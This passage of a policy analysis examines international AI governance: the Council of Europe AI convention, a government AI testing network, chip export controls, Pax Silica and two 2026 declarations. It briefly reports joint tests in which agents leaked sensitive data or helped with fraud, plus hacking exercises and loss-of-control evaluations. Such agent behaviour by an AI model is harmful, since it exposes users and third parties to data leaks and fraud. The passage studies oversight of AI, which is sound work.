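Article 3(1)(b) covers the activities of companies that are not acting for a public authority, which include most of what AI developers do. Every party must address the risks from these activities, either by applying to the companies the same principles and obligations that bind its public bodies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. According to the explanatory report, the second option does not necessarily require new laws, and voluntary measures can be enough. A government could perhaps rely on safety promises that its companies have already made.

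The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists declarations made by three signatories as of October 2026. Norway chose the stricter option when it signed, and the EU did the same when it ratified. The EU declared that it "will apply the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to companies that market or use AI systems in the EU. It will do so through its own AI Act, so the declaration probably adds little to those companies' existing duties.

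Ukraine chose the looser option and promised to "take other appropriate measures". Its declaration mostly repeats the treaty's wording and names no measures, so other governments cannot tell what Ukrainian companies will have to do. This weakens the main safeguard in this article, the requirement that each party make its approach public.

The convention forbids reservations, except one for federal states, but Article 3(1)(b) gives governments much of the freedom that a reservation would. A party can also change its declaration at any time. The drafters expected parties that chose the looser option to develop their approach as their national regulation evolved, but nothing in the article stops a party from moving from the stricter option to the looser one.

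This arrangement resembles Gilligan's model of treaties in which members accept different duties. The United States could join without passing a law on its AI companies, and the EU would not have to relax its own rules. But in Gilligan's model, states bargain over each member's duties, while under the convention each party sets its own terms for private companies and the others have to accept them.

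### What negotiators gave up for wider membership

The Council began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that a 2021 consultation found broad support for a binding text but disagreement about regulating companies and how strong monitoring should be. Only the Council's member states could vote in the negotiations that followed, but Hoxtell's interviews indicate that two non-members, the European Commission and the United States, dominated them.

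American officials had no comprehensive AI law to guide them and did not want to act before Congress did. They pushed for general principles that would cover only governments' own use of AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted flexibility, especially in how the treaty would treat private companies.

The Commission wanted a treaty that would fit the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. It deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation began only the following spring. The Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, then put wide membership ahead of an ambitious text. They gave up little by doing so because the AI Act would apply to them whatever the treaty said.

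Campaign groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, which took part without a vote, objected that the treaty could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. They wanted independent oversight and explicit bans on unacceptable uses of AI. The two strongest negotiators had little reason to support them, because the EU already had strict rules coming and the United States did not want such rules for its companies.

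The final text covers private companies, but Article 3(1)(b) gives states a choice in how they apply it to them. The negotiators made that concession before they knew whether the states that wanted it would ratify. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have signed but not ratified. A future AI treaty could make such concessions conditional, for instance by letting an easier option expire if the states that asked for it have not ratified by a set date.

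### Two years of signatures and one ratification

Nearly half of the signatories signed on the first day. The dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database.

| Date | Event | Total signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Sept 2024 | Andorra, the EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the UK and the US sign | 10 |
| 5 Nov 2024 | Montenegro signs | 11 |
| 11 Feb 2025 | Canada and Japan sign | 13 |
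| 27 Feb 2025 | Liechtenstein signs | 14 |
| 27 Mar 2025 | Switzerland signs | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine signs | 16 |
| 2 Sept 2025 | Uruguay signs | 17 |
| 9 Dec 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina signs | 18 |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Armenia signs | 19 |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia signs | 20 |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania signs | 21 |

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. It has not met either requirement. The EU ratified it at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

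The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that begins with the fifth ratification. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, three of them Council members, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, almost 31 months after it opened for signature. Marija Pejčinović Burić, the Council's Secretary General at the time of the signing, hoped ratifications would follow quickly, according to *UK and US among first signatories of global AI treaty*.

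This is unusual compared with two of the Council's older treaties on digital technology. Convention 108, on data protection, opened for signature in January 1981, and the Budapest Convention, on cybercrime, opened in November 2001.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Ratifications after 25 months | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection, 1981 | 5 Council members | 1 | 56 months |
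| Cybercrime, 2001 | 5, including 3 Council members | 4 | 31 months |
| AI, 2024 | 5, including 3 Council members | 1 | Not yet in force |

The AI convention has far fewer ratifications than the cybercrime convention had at the same age. It is level with the data protection convention, although France became the second state to ratify that treaty a month after this stage. The Council also had only 21 members in 1981, so fewer states could have ratified. Both older treaties later spread well beyond Europe, and the cybercrime convention now has about 80 parties. Of the states that signed the cybercrime convention on the first day, the United States took almost five years to ratify it, Japan more than ten and Canada more than thirteen. It is normal that these three have not ratified the AI convention after two years, but the convention also lacks the smaller European states that usually ratify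 first.

### Why so few have ratified

This is partly because the EU joined as a single party. Sweden, France, Spain, Norway and Germany brought the data protection convention into force, and Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania did the same for the cybercrime convention. Eight of those ten states are now in the EU. No EU member has signed the AI convention separately, so unless that changes, the three required Council members must come from the 19 outside the EU. Fifteen of those 19 have signed, but many are small or have more urgent problems, such as the war in Ukraine.

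The number of ratifications understates the convention's success. Once the convention is in force, the EU's single ratification will extend it to 27 countries. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the European Community and its member states were counted separately.

EU procedure was slow as well. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, nine months after signing. The European Parliament had consented by mid-March 2026, with 455 votes in favour, 101 against and 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. EU governments still had to approve the decision, and the EU ratified the convention 20 months after signing. The EU already had the laws it needed, so countries that have to write new ones could take longer.

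Procedure explains less of the delay in the United Kingdom. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* notes that the government has to lay the treaty before Parliament. The government can normally ratify if neither House objects within 21 sitting days, but it had not ratified more than two years after signing.

The United States changed government four months after it signed the convention. According to Hoxtell, officials under President Biden had seen the treaty as a way for democracies to agree on responsible government use of AI, and as a tool in their rivalry with China. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025, and US ratification has looked unlikely since then. The US position cannot directly explain why the convention is not in force, because any five signatories, including at least three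 Council members, could bring it into force by ratifying it. But the change of government may have made ratification less attractive to states that wanted common rules with the United States. Ten more states have signed since Trump took office, though signing requires very little of a government.

A government also gains little by ratifying early. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis appears in Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), argues that governments get a good reputation from signing alone. Ratification would bring the conference of the parties closer, and its interpretations of the convention could gradually narrow governments' freedom to regulate. Jimoh thinks this makes governments cautious, especially if their competitors do not accept similar duties.

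The text supports this argument because it reserves almost no benefits for members. Article 25 encourages parties to help states that have not joined and to include them in exchanges of information. The convention has no fund for poorer countries, and parties from outside the Council must help pay for the conference. The older treaties offered members more. Members of the data protection convention generally could not block transfers of personal data to one another on privacy grounds, and police in members of the cybercrime convention could use it to get electronic evidence from other members.

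It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, but the convention's strictness is an unlikely explanation. It has no penalties and no numerical targets, the feature that most clearly discouraged states from ratifying environmental treaties. Its loose duties removed one reason to stay out, but they gave governments little incentive to join quickly.

The states most likely to ratify next may be those hoping to join the EU, such as Albania, Moldova and Montenegro. They will have to adopt the AI Act anyway, so ratifying the convention would add little work and would let them show progress. Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania were in a similar position when they ratified the cybercrime convention, just before joining the EU in 2004.

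### Weak duties and the prospect of stronger ones

Critics argue that a treaty this flexible barely constrains anyone. In The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, Mahmoud Javadi objects to the exemption for national security and calls the choice it gives states on private companies a "get-out clause". Barristers at Doughty Street Chambers find that much of the wording encourages good practice rather than setting out precise legal rights. Commentators in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* complain about the lack of enforcement.

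The EU's ratification does not show that these critics are wrong. The EU accepted the stricter option because its AI Act already met it, so the treaty has probably changed European behaviour very little. Von Stein raised the same doubt about the states that accepted the IMF's rules on payments. Better evidence of the convention's effect would be a state that ratified it and then passed a law or opened a complaints system it had not already planned.

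Defenders reply that AI rules need to work in many legal systems. Chatham House sees value in a binding framework that reaches beyond Europe while letting each country adapt its laws to local circumstances. Hoxtell expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effect but thinks the compromises made it easier to join and more adaptable to new technology. A precise rule from 2024 about particular kinds of models could already be out of date, but a duty to assess risks still applies.

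But most countries cannot join the convention yet. Until it enters into force, only the Council's members, the EU and the eleven other states that helped negotiate it can join. Five of those eleven have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Any other country, such as India, Brazil or South Korea, has to wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited, which requires the consent of every party. Slow ratification is therefore delaying the wide membership for which the negotiators gave up stronger duties.

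Strengthening the text would also be difficult. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one government can block it. The drafters intended amendments for fairly minor changes and expected major changes to come through separate protocols. The Montreal Protocol's members could tighten existing limits for everyone without new ratifications, but the AI convention has no such procedure.

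In 2018 the Council of Europe opened a protocol to modernise Convention 108, its data protection treaty, but five years later the protocol still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect. An additional protocol to the AI convention could avoid this problem if it needed only a few ratifications and bound only the states that joined it. It could, for example, require the stricter option for private companies, which Norway and the EU have already chosen. Such a protocol would gain members faster if it also offered them a benefit. For example, members could accept each other's safety tests, so that companies would not have to repeat them in each country.

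## Informal cooperation on model testing and chip supply

Governments can share safety tests without waiting for a protocol to the AI convention. Nine countries and the EU have worked together on testing AI models since 2024 without a treaty, and a larger group led by the United States cooperates on chip supply. Neither group required states to ratify anything, but a member can leave or do very little without breaking international law.

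### The testing network

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network of government bodies that study AI safety, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its membership had not changed by July 2026, judging by the list in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

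Germany and Italy signed the statement in Seoul that led to the network, but only the EU represents them in it. India and Israel are not members, and neither is China, the only country besides the United States that develops AI on a large scale. Belfield reported in 2024 that China had committed to setting up its own safety institute, so a lack of suitable institutions probably does not explain its absence.

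Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised very little. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and helping other countries take part. Each paragraph starts with "We plan" and includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A member that shared no test results for a year would not clearly have broken a commitment.

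In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the group's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the group's evolving priorities, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The American institute had already changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the center takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The last of these aims would make it hard to invite China.

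The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) completed its first guidance in July 2026, 20 months after its launch. It advises outside testers on how to run existing automated tests of language models. For example, they should write down in advance what a test is meant to measure, and compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample of answers. The guidance doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, or how to interpret results. A rule about when a developer may release a frontier model would depend on most of these omitted topics.

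### What the joint tests found

Members ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and mid-2025. The third was the largest and covered agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine of the ten members as participants, with the United States absent.

Singapore led the first part, which tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with about 1,200 simulated tools. Two other models graded their behaviour, and people in the participating countries checked the grades.

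The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks, slightly more than in other languages overall. In its best language, one model behaved safely in about 57% of tasks and the other in about 35%. Even the best combinations of model and risk reached only 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier joint test of ordinary conversations. This is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe, because the models and topics differed between the two tests and the dataset was small.

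The automatic grading was also unreliable. One model's grades differed from people's in about 23% of cases and the other's in about 28%, and in most languages the models graded more leniently than people did. If an international agreement relied on automatic grading alone, some unsafe models would probably pass.

In the second part, the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two open models the same hacking exercises. Each model had ten tries at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per try. The institutes then varied the settings one at a time to see how much the results changed.

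Most of the changes had little effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. One model did worse when the testers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, while the other barely changed. Software bugs were a larger problem, affecting the agents in 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The bugs did not make those tasks impossible, but the scores may understate what the models could do. Governments that accepted each other's tests would therefore need to agree on the software and settings as well as the questions.

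The institutes were studying how to test and did not name the models, so no government could have used the results to delay a release. Such joint testing is useful preparation for a treaty on evaluation, but it has not yet required a government to act on a dangerous model.

### Ministers from the Five Eyes countries

The Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, have also discussed closer scrutiny of frontier models. Their home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. All five countries except New Zealand belong to the testing network.

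In the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), the ministers committed to work more closely with companies, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", partly to strengthen cyber security. They also "discussed" which characteristics of a model might require more attention from governments, but made no commitment on such scrutiny. The statement does not name any characteristics or set a threshold.

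That June the United States restricted foreign nationals' access to two advanced models from the American company Anthropic, as NDTV reported, and it lifted the restriction in July. The ministers' statement does not mention the restriction, but the episode shows that even close allies had no secure right to use American models.

### Export controls

Cooperation on chips, by contrast, began when the United States was already restricting sales through export controls. These national laws require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them.

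American export controls can also apply to companies in other countries. If a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan, American law can require TSMC to get a licence because it uses American equipment and software. If TSMC made the chips without one, the United States could fine it and cut off the technology it needs to keep its factories running.

China never agreed to these rules, and neither did most of the countries whose companies lose sales. Some governments have adopted similar controls. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, the Netherlands and Japan had brought their controls closer to the American ones before the newer chip group existed.

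That cooperation has limits. The MATCH Act, which the US Congress is adding to its annual defence bill, would further restrict ASML from selling and servicing some of its older chipmaking machines in China. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose this, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). In December 2026 ASML and seven other large European companies announced a coalition to reduce Europe's dependence on both the United States and China. A country can impose export controls without anyone else's consent, but they also encourage other countries to build their own supply chains, which would eventually weaken the controls.

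The nuclear suppliers' conditions also let a buyer get a reactor by accepting inspection, whereas American chip controls list no safety duties that China could accept in return for chips. The controls can slow China's AI development, but they give it little reason to make that development safer.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its founding declaration is not binding. The signatories said they intended to pursue joint ventures and shared investments, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. They also said they would protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern" and build trusted data centres, cables and AI models.

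| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 12 Dec 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US |
| 12 Jan 2026 | Qatar |
| 14 Jan 2026 | United Arab Emirates |
| 20 Feb 2026 | India |
| 17 Mar 2026 | Sweden |
| By May 2026 | Finland, Norway, the Philippines |
| Announced in June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama |

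The dates come mainly from news reports, including MeriTalk's on Qatar and Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026), and from the online encyclopedia entry *Pax Silica*. The June names come from Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The table is slightly incomplete. dpa-AFX's *Norway Joins US-led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) calls Norway the fifteenth signatory but names only fourteen, and the total had reached 25 by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

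Taiwan, Canada and the EU attended the Pax Silica launch as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The EU later signed. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts Taiwan as part of the group but notes that critics object to the absence of Canada and Mexico.

The benefits of joining Pax Silica are mostly economic and rather vague. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions stronger supply chains and new opportunities for European business. When Norway joined, the United States affirmed that the two countries would keep expanding market access for industry. Neither statement guarantees a member any chips. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the benefits for partners as weak and notes that foreign companies appear ineligible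 for the American AI export programme.

In June 2026, even more countries, 35 in total, signed a separate, looser statement on AI opportunity, which favours policies for growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

On 15 November 2026, ten members went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. It calls the protection of AI supply chains a "shared endeavour" and proposes five working groups, including ones on supply chain cooperation and security, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The text covers many areas, including raw materials, ports and power systems. But it has no common list of controlled technology and no binding limits on exports, as 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out. The Chinese news site also reports that some EU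 governments feared the rules were broad enough to limit their freedom to regulate technology.

Ten of the 25 members signed that day. This is weak evidence that the others objected, because the United States had described the meeting as one for the group's founders, and all ten signatories had joined Pax Silica by February. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days.

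### China's objection

China argues that groups like Pax Silica force countries to choose between it and the United States. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised "exclusive small circles" and "forcing countries to pick sides", according to The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI*. He said countries should be free to choose AI products based on their own needs and the market. After the San Francisco meeting, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

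The objection is partly right, because a promise to keep technology from "countries of concern" separates members from outsiders, and the United States clearly wants its partners to depend less on China. But the declaration does not require members to stop trading with China, and countries that trade heavily with China, such as Singapore, Australia and Kazakhstan, have joined. American export controls do much more to force countries to choose between the United States and China, and they apply to members and non-members of Pax Silica alike.

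China also has an interest in keeping its rivals from coordinating, since it supplies many of the minerals they need. But China's complaint would matter for any future agreement on compute, because if it sees a chip group mainly as a way to hold it back, it is unlikely to accept inspections from that group.

### How the two groups compare

| | Testing network | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A government body that works on AI safety or testing | Signing the declaration, with US approval in practice |
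| What outsiders miss | Joint tests and early exchange of methods | Investment projects, working groups and closer access to US officials |
| Growth | 10 members at launch, 10 after 20 months | 7 signatories at launch, 25 after about eight months |
| If a member does not perform | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

Pax Silica has grown much faster than the testing network and the AI convention, which took 21 months to gain 21 signatories. This is probably partly because Pax Silica is easier to join. Norway joined when its ambassador in Washington signed a document, whereas a country needs technical staff to contribute to joint tests. The two groups may also look for different members, since a testing network gains little from a country that cannot test models, while a supply group can use one with minerals or, like Panama, an important shipping route.

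Pax Silica's growth added less than the number of new members suggests. According to location figures drawn from Epoch AI's data, countries other than the United States and China together host only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the 18 new signatories could not have added more than that. For chip production, the most important addition was the Netherlands, home of ASML.

The testing network publishes its guidance, so other countries have little reason to join. Publishing is still sensible, since better testing anywhere makes dangerous releases less likely. Chips would be a stronger incentive, but Pax Silica has not made access to them conditional on membership, so it has not shown whether states would accept strict duties in return.

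Neither the testing network nor Pax Silica has a way to penalize a member that does nothing. The United States is not listed among the participants in the third joint test, yet it stayed in the network and hosted the next major meeting in San Diego. In Pax Silica, the United States could restrict exports to an uncooperative partner under its own laws, but most other members have no similar way to respond if the United States fails to keep its promises.

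### What governments gain and lose by staying informal

An informal group doesn't need ratification, so it can start as soon as a few governments agree, and its founders can leave out states that would slow the negotiations. Such a group can also change quickly. The testing network adopted a new name and a narrower purpose within 13 months, while an amendment to the AI convention would need every party's acceptance.

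Informal cooperation also makes it easier to include Taiwan, the home of TSMC. A chip treaty without Taiwan would have a serious gap, but most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could hardly join a treaty open to all UN members. It can attend meetings of an informal group without governments having to settle whether it is a state.

The same flexibility makes these groups unreliable. Their founding texts require no notice from a state that wants to leave, whereas even the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a short notice period. A new government can also lose interest without formally leaving. Companies and foreign governments are therefore less willing to invest in anything that depends on the group, such as a shared testing centre.

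Leaving out rivals limits cooperation on model testing and chip supply in different ways. Testers can examine a Chinese model without China's help if its developer has published it, and the joint tests have already used open models. They cannot examine a model that a Chinese company keeps to itself. A group without China can make foreign chips harder to buy there, but it cannot check Chinese data centres.

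The two groups have no known formal tie, although at least seven of the testing network's ten members have also signed Pax Silica. Neither group requires its members to join the other, and a country does not have to test its models to receive chips. Belfield and others have proposed such a link, but it would be difficult to set up with the groups as they are, because the testing network has not agreed what counts as a safe result and the United States makes most of the important decisions about chip exports alone.

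## Two declarations of September 2026: control of frontier models and light regulation

In September 2026 governments issued two non-binding declarations with different aims. On 2 September ministers of the G20 (19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union) agreed on the Carolina Principles, an American proposal for light regulation of new technologies. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an appeal for mandatory safety tests and the study of a new international body.

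The United States, China and Russia supported the Carolina Principles from the start. The Call opened with 20 countries, not including the United States or China. This fits the idea that weaker texts gain members faster, but the two declarations also differ in many ways besides strictness.

### What each text asks for

The table compares the demands in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) with those in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

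| Subject | Carolina Principles | Call for Control |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging technologies in general | Frontier AI models |
| Testing | Supervised real-world trials that help bring products into use | Mandatory tests before release, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks |
| Rules | Existing sector rules where appropriate, and new ones only for gaps | Common standards that governments develop and coordinate |
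| Serious incidents | No provision | Shared reporting |
| International action | Voluntary cooperation, with each country making its own policy | Study of an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds |
| Legal force | None | None |

The Carolina Principles contain 24 aims, most of them about funding research, running trials and bringing inventions to market. The principles don't mention AI, although the G20 ministers' longer statement of the same day does. One aim is for governments to consider what a country loses by adopting a technology late or not at all. None of the aims deals with models that escape control or help someone build a weapon.

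Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* and InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the principles urge governments not to create new AI regulators. The published text has no such clause. A government could set up an AI regulator to fill a gap in its laws and still follow the principles, which use the phrase "where appropriate" four times. A day earlier, the United States had pressed the other members not to create new AI rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The agreed wording is softer, so American negotiators probably gave up some of what they wanted in exchange for unanimity.

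The Call is also less demanding than its title suggests. Its signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but do not promise to require these tests by law. They ask UN members only to "explore creating" an institution. Governments would still have to negotiate the capability thresholds and any worldwide testing system (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

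Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the IAEA within the United Nations. But he wants to keep other options open so that governments do not reject the idea just because it is tied to the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, director of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to hold developers liable now, under existing European legislation and laws against hacking. The slow ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention supports his point about timing. But existing laws work only where governments are willing to enforce them, and they give one country little control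 over models that a company trains and keeps in another.

### Who supported them

IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said all 20 countries had agreed to the Carolina Principles. The text does not list its supporters and refers only to the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", North Carolina. The United States planned to present the principles to G20 leaders for formal adoption at their December 2026 summit in Doral, Florida. At the start of that month, the leaders had not yet adopted them.

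The Call had 22 signatories from 20 countries at its launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Leaders of other countries can still sign. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch, according to *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

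Five of the countries that signed the Call belong to the G20: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. So does the EU. Supporting both texts is consistent, because the Carolina Principles allow new rules where existing law leaves a gap and do not rule out international discussions. InfoCom reported that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen spoke in favour of innovation at Chapel Hill, but also warned of attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination.

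### Why some large states stayed out of the Call

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. At Chapel Hill he said the American message was "very simple: we want more growth and innovation around the world". An institution that could verify how developers behave would spend much of its time checking American companies.

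China's reasons are less clear, since its government says it supports human control of AI. Around the time of the G20 meeting, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over the technology, according to Business Standard. That complaint was about American companies and came before the Call, but it suggests that China would distrust testing standards written mainly by Western governments.

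France seems to share most of the Call's aims. In June President Emmanuel Macron urged wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). France did not sign in September, and its AI minister gave no immediate explanation. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that not signing did not mean opposing the text. On 9 November Macron launched his own declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists the Call for Control among the efforts it builds on. France may have preferred to lead its own initiative.

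The same may be true of the United Kingdom, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and has its own plans for an international text. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). That is a plausible reason for Japan to stay out of a text in favour of common standards, though she did not give it as the reason.

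India's absence is the hardest to explain. It has joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supply, and may not have wanted to annoy the United States. But Australia and Singapore belong to Pax Silica too, and both signed the Call.

### Whether the weaker text gained members faster

The Carolina Principles cover far more of the world's AI computing capacity than the other declaration, because the United States and China host most of it. But the principles don't specify what companies should do when they use this capacity to train frontier models, so their wide coverage does little for safety.

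The forum also explains much of the difference. G20 ministers work by consensus, so a joint text normally appears only if every government present accepts it. The Carolina Principles could be issued only with full support, and outsiders never see the proposals that fail. Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, could launch their Call with however many leaders were willing to sign.

The launch dates also do not show how quickly governments joined, because each text had been negotiated privately and already had its first supporters when it appeared. A fair comparison of speed would start when the sponsors first circulated a draft.

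The sponsors had unequal influence as well. The United States chaired the G20, and many other members depend on American chips and AI models. Because the text required little of them, some may have supported it to keep good relations with the United States. Finland and Norway do not belong to the G20 and have nothing comparable to offer.

The two texts also burden different states. Most of the Call's signatories have no frontier developer at home, so mandatory testing would fall mainly on companies in the United States and China. Kenya or Latvia could support a strict testing rule with almost no burden on its own industry. The United States and China both stayed out, as one would expect if strict duties discourage the states that have to carry them out. This doesn't explain why Japan and India also stayed out, since testing rules would have burdened them much less.

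The Paris Call also favours more control and is somewhat more specific than the Call for Control. According to Libnanews, developers commit to reporting known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would hold the non-sensitive results. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The announcement gives no timetable or penalties.

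Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. All except France had already signed the Call for Control, so the new text added only one state to the group. Six signatories is far fewer than 20, but leaders of only eight countries joined Macron in the video meeting, so two thirds of the national leaders present signed. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part without signing. The Paris Call looks less popular if one counts signatures, but not necessarily if one counts the share of those invited who signed.

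A cleaner test would have one sponsor offer the same states both a weak and a strong version of a text. The September declarations are far from such a test, so although they are consistent with the claim that weaker texts gain members faster, they add very little evidence for it.

### The US–China dialogue

President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington the same week Stubb and Støre launched the Call. Afterwards the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could be useful even without limits on AI development. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a badly configured test, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Washington could correct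 the mistake.

The Call also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, so the two largest countries absent from it have accepted a limited version of one of its demands. There is no evidence that the Call persuaded them. A channel between two governments leaves out every other country that an incident might affect.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), noted that no written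 statement from the talks included this agreement.

The dialogue brings together the two states that matter most for frontier training. But without an agreed text, each government can describe its promises differently, and neither can show that the other has broken one.

### Singapore's suggestion and the Manchester Compact

Singapore, one of the Call's first signatories, has suggested a framework convention on AI under the United Nations, to which states could later add protocols. If the convention were open to every UN member from the start, countries such as India and Brazil could join without the invitation that the Council of Europe's convention requires. A UN convention would be poorly suited to rules on chips, though, because Taiwan could hardly become a party. Wide membership also would not guarantee that states later accept strict protocols, as the climate convention showed.

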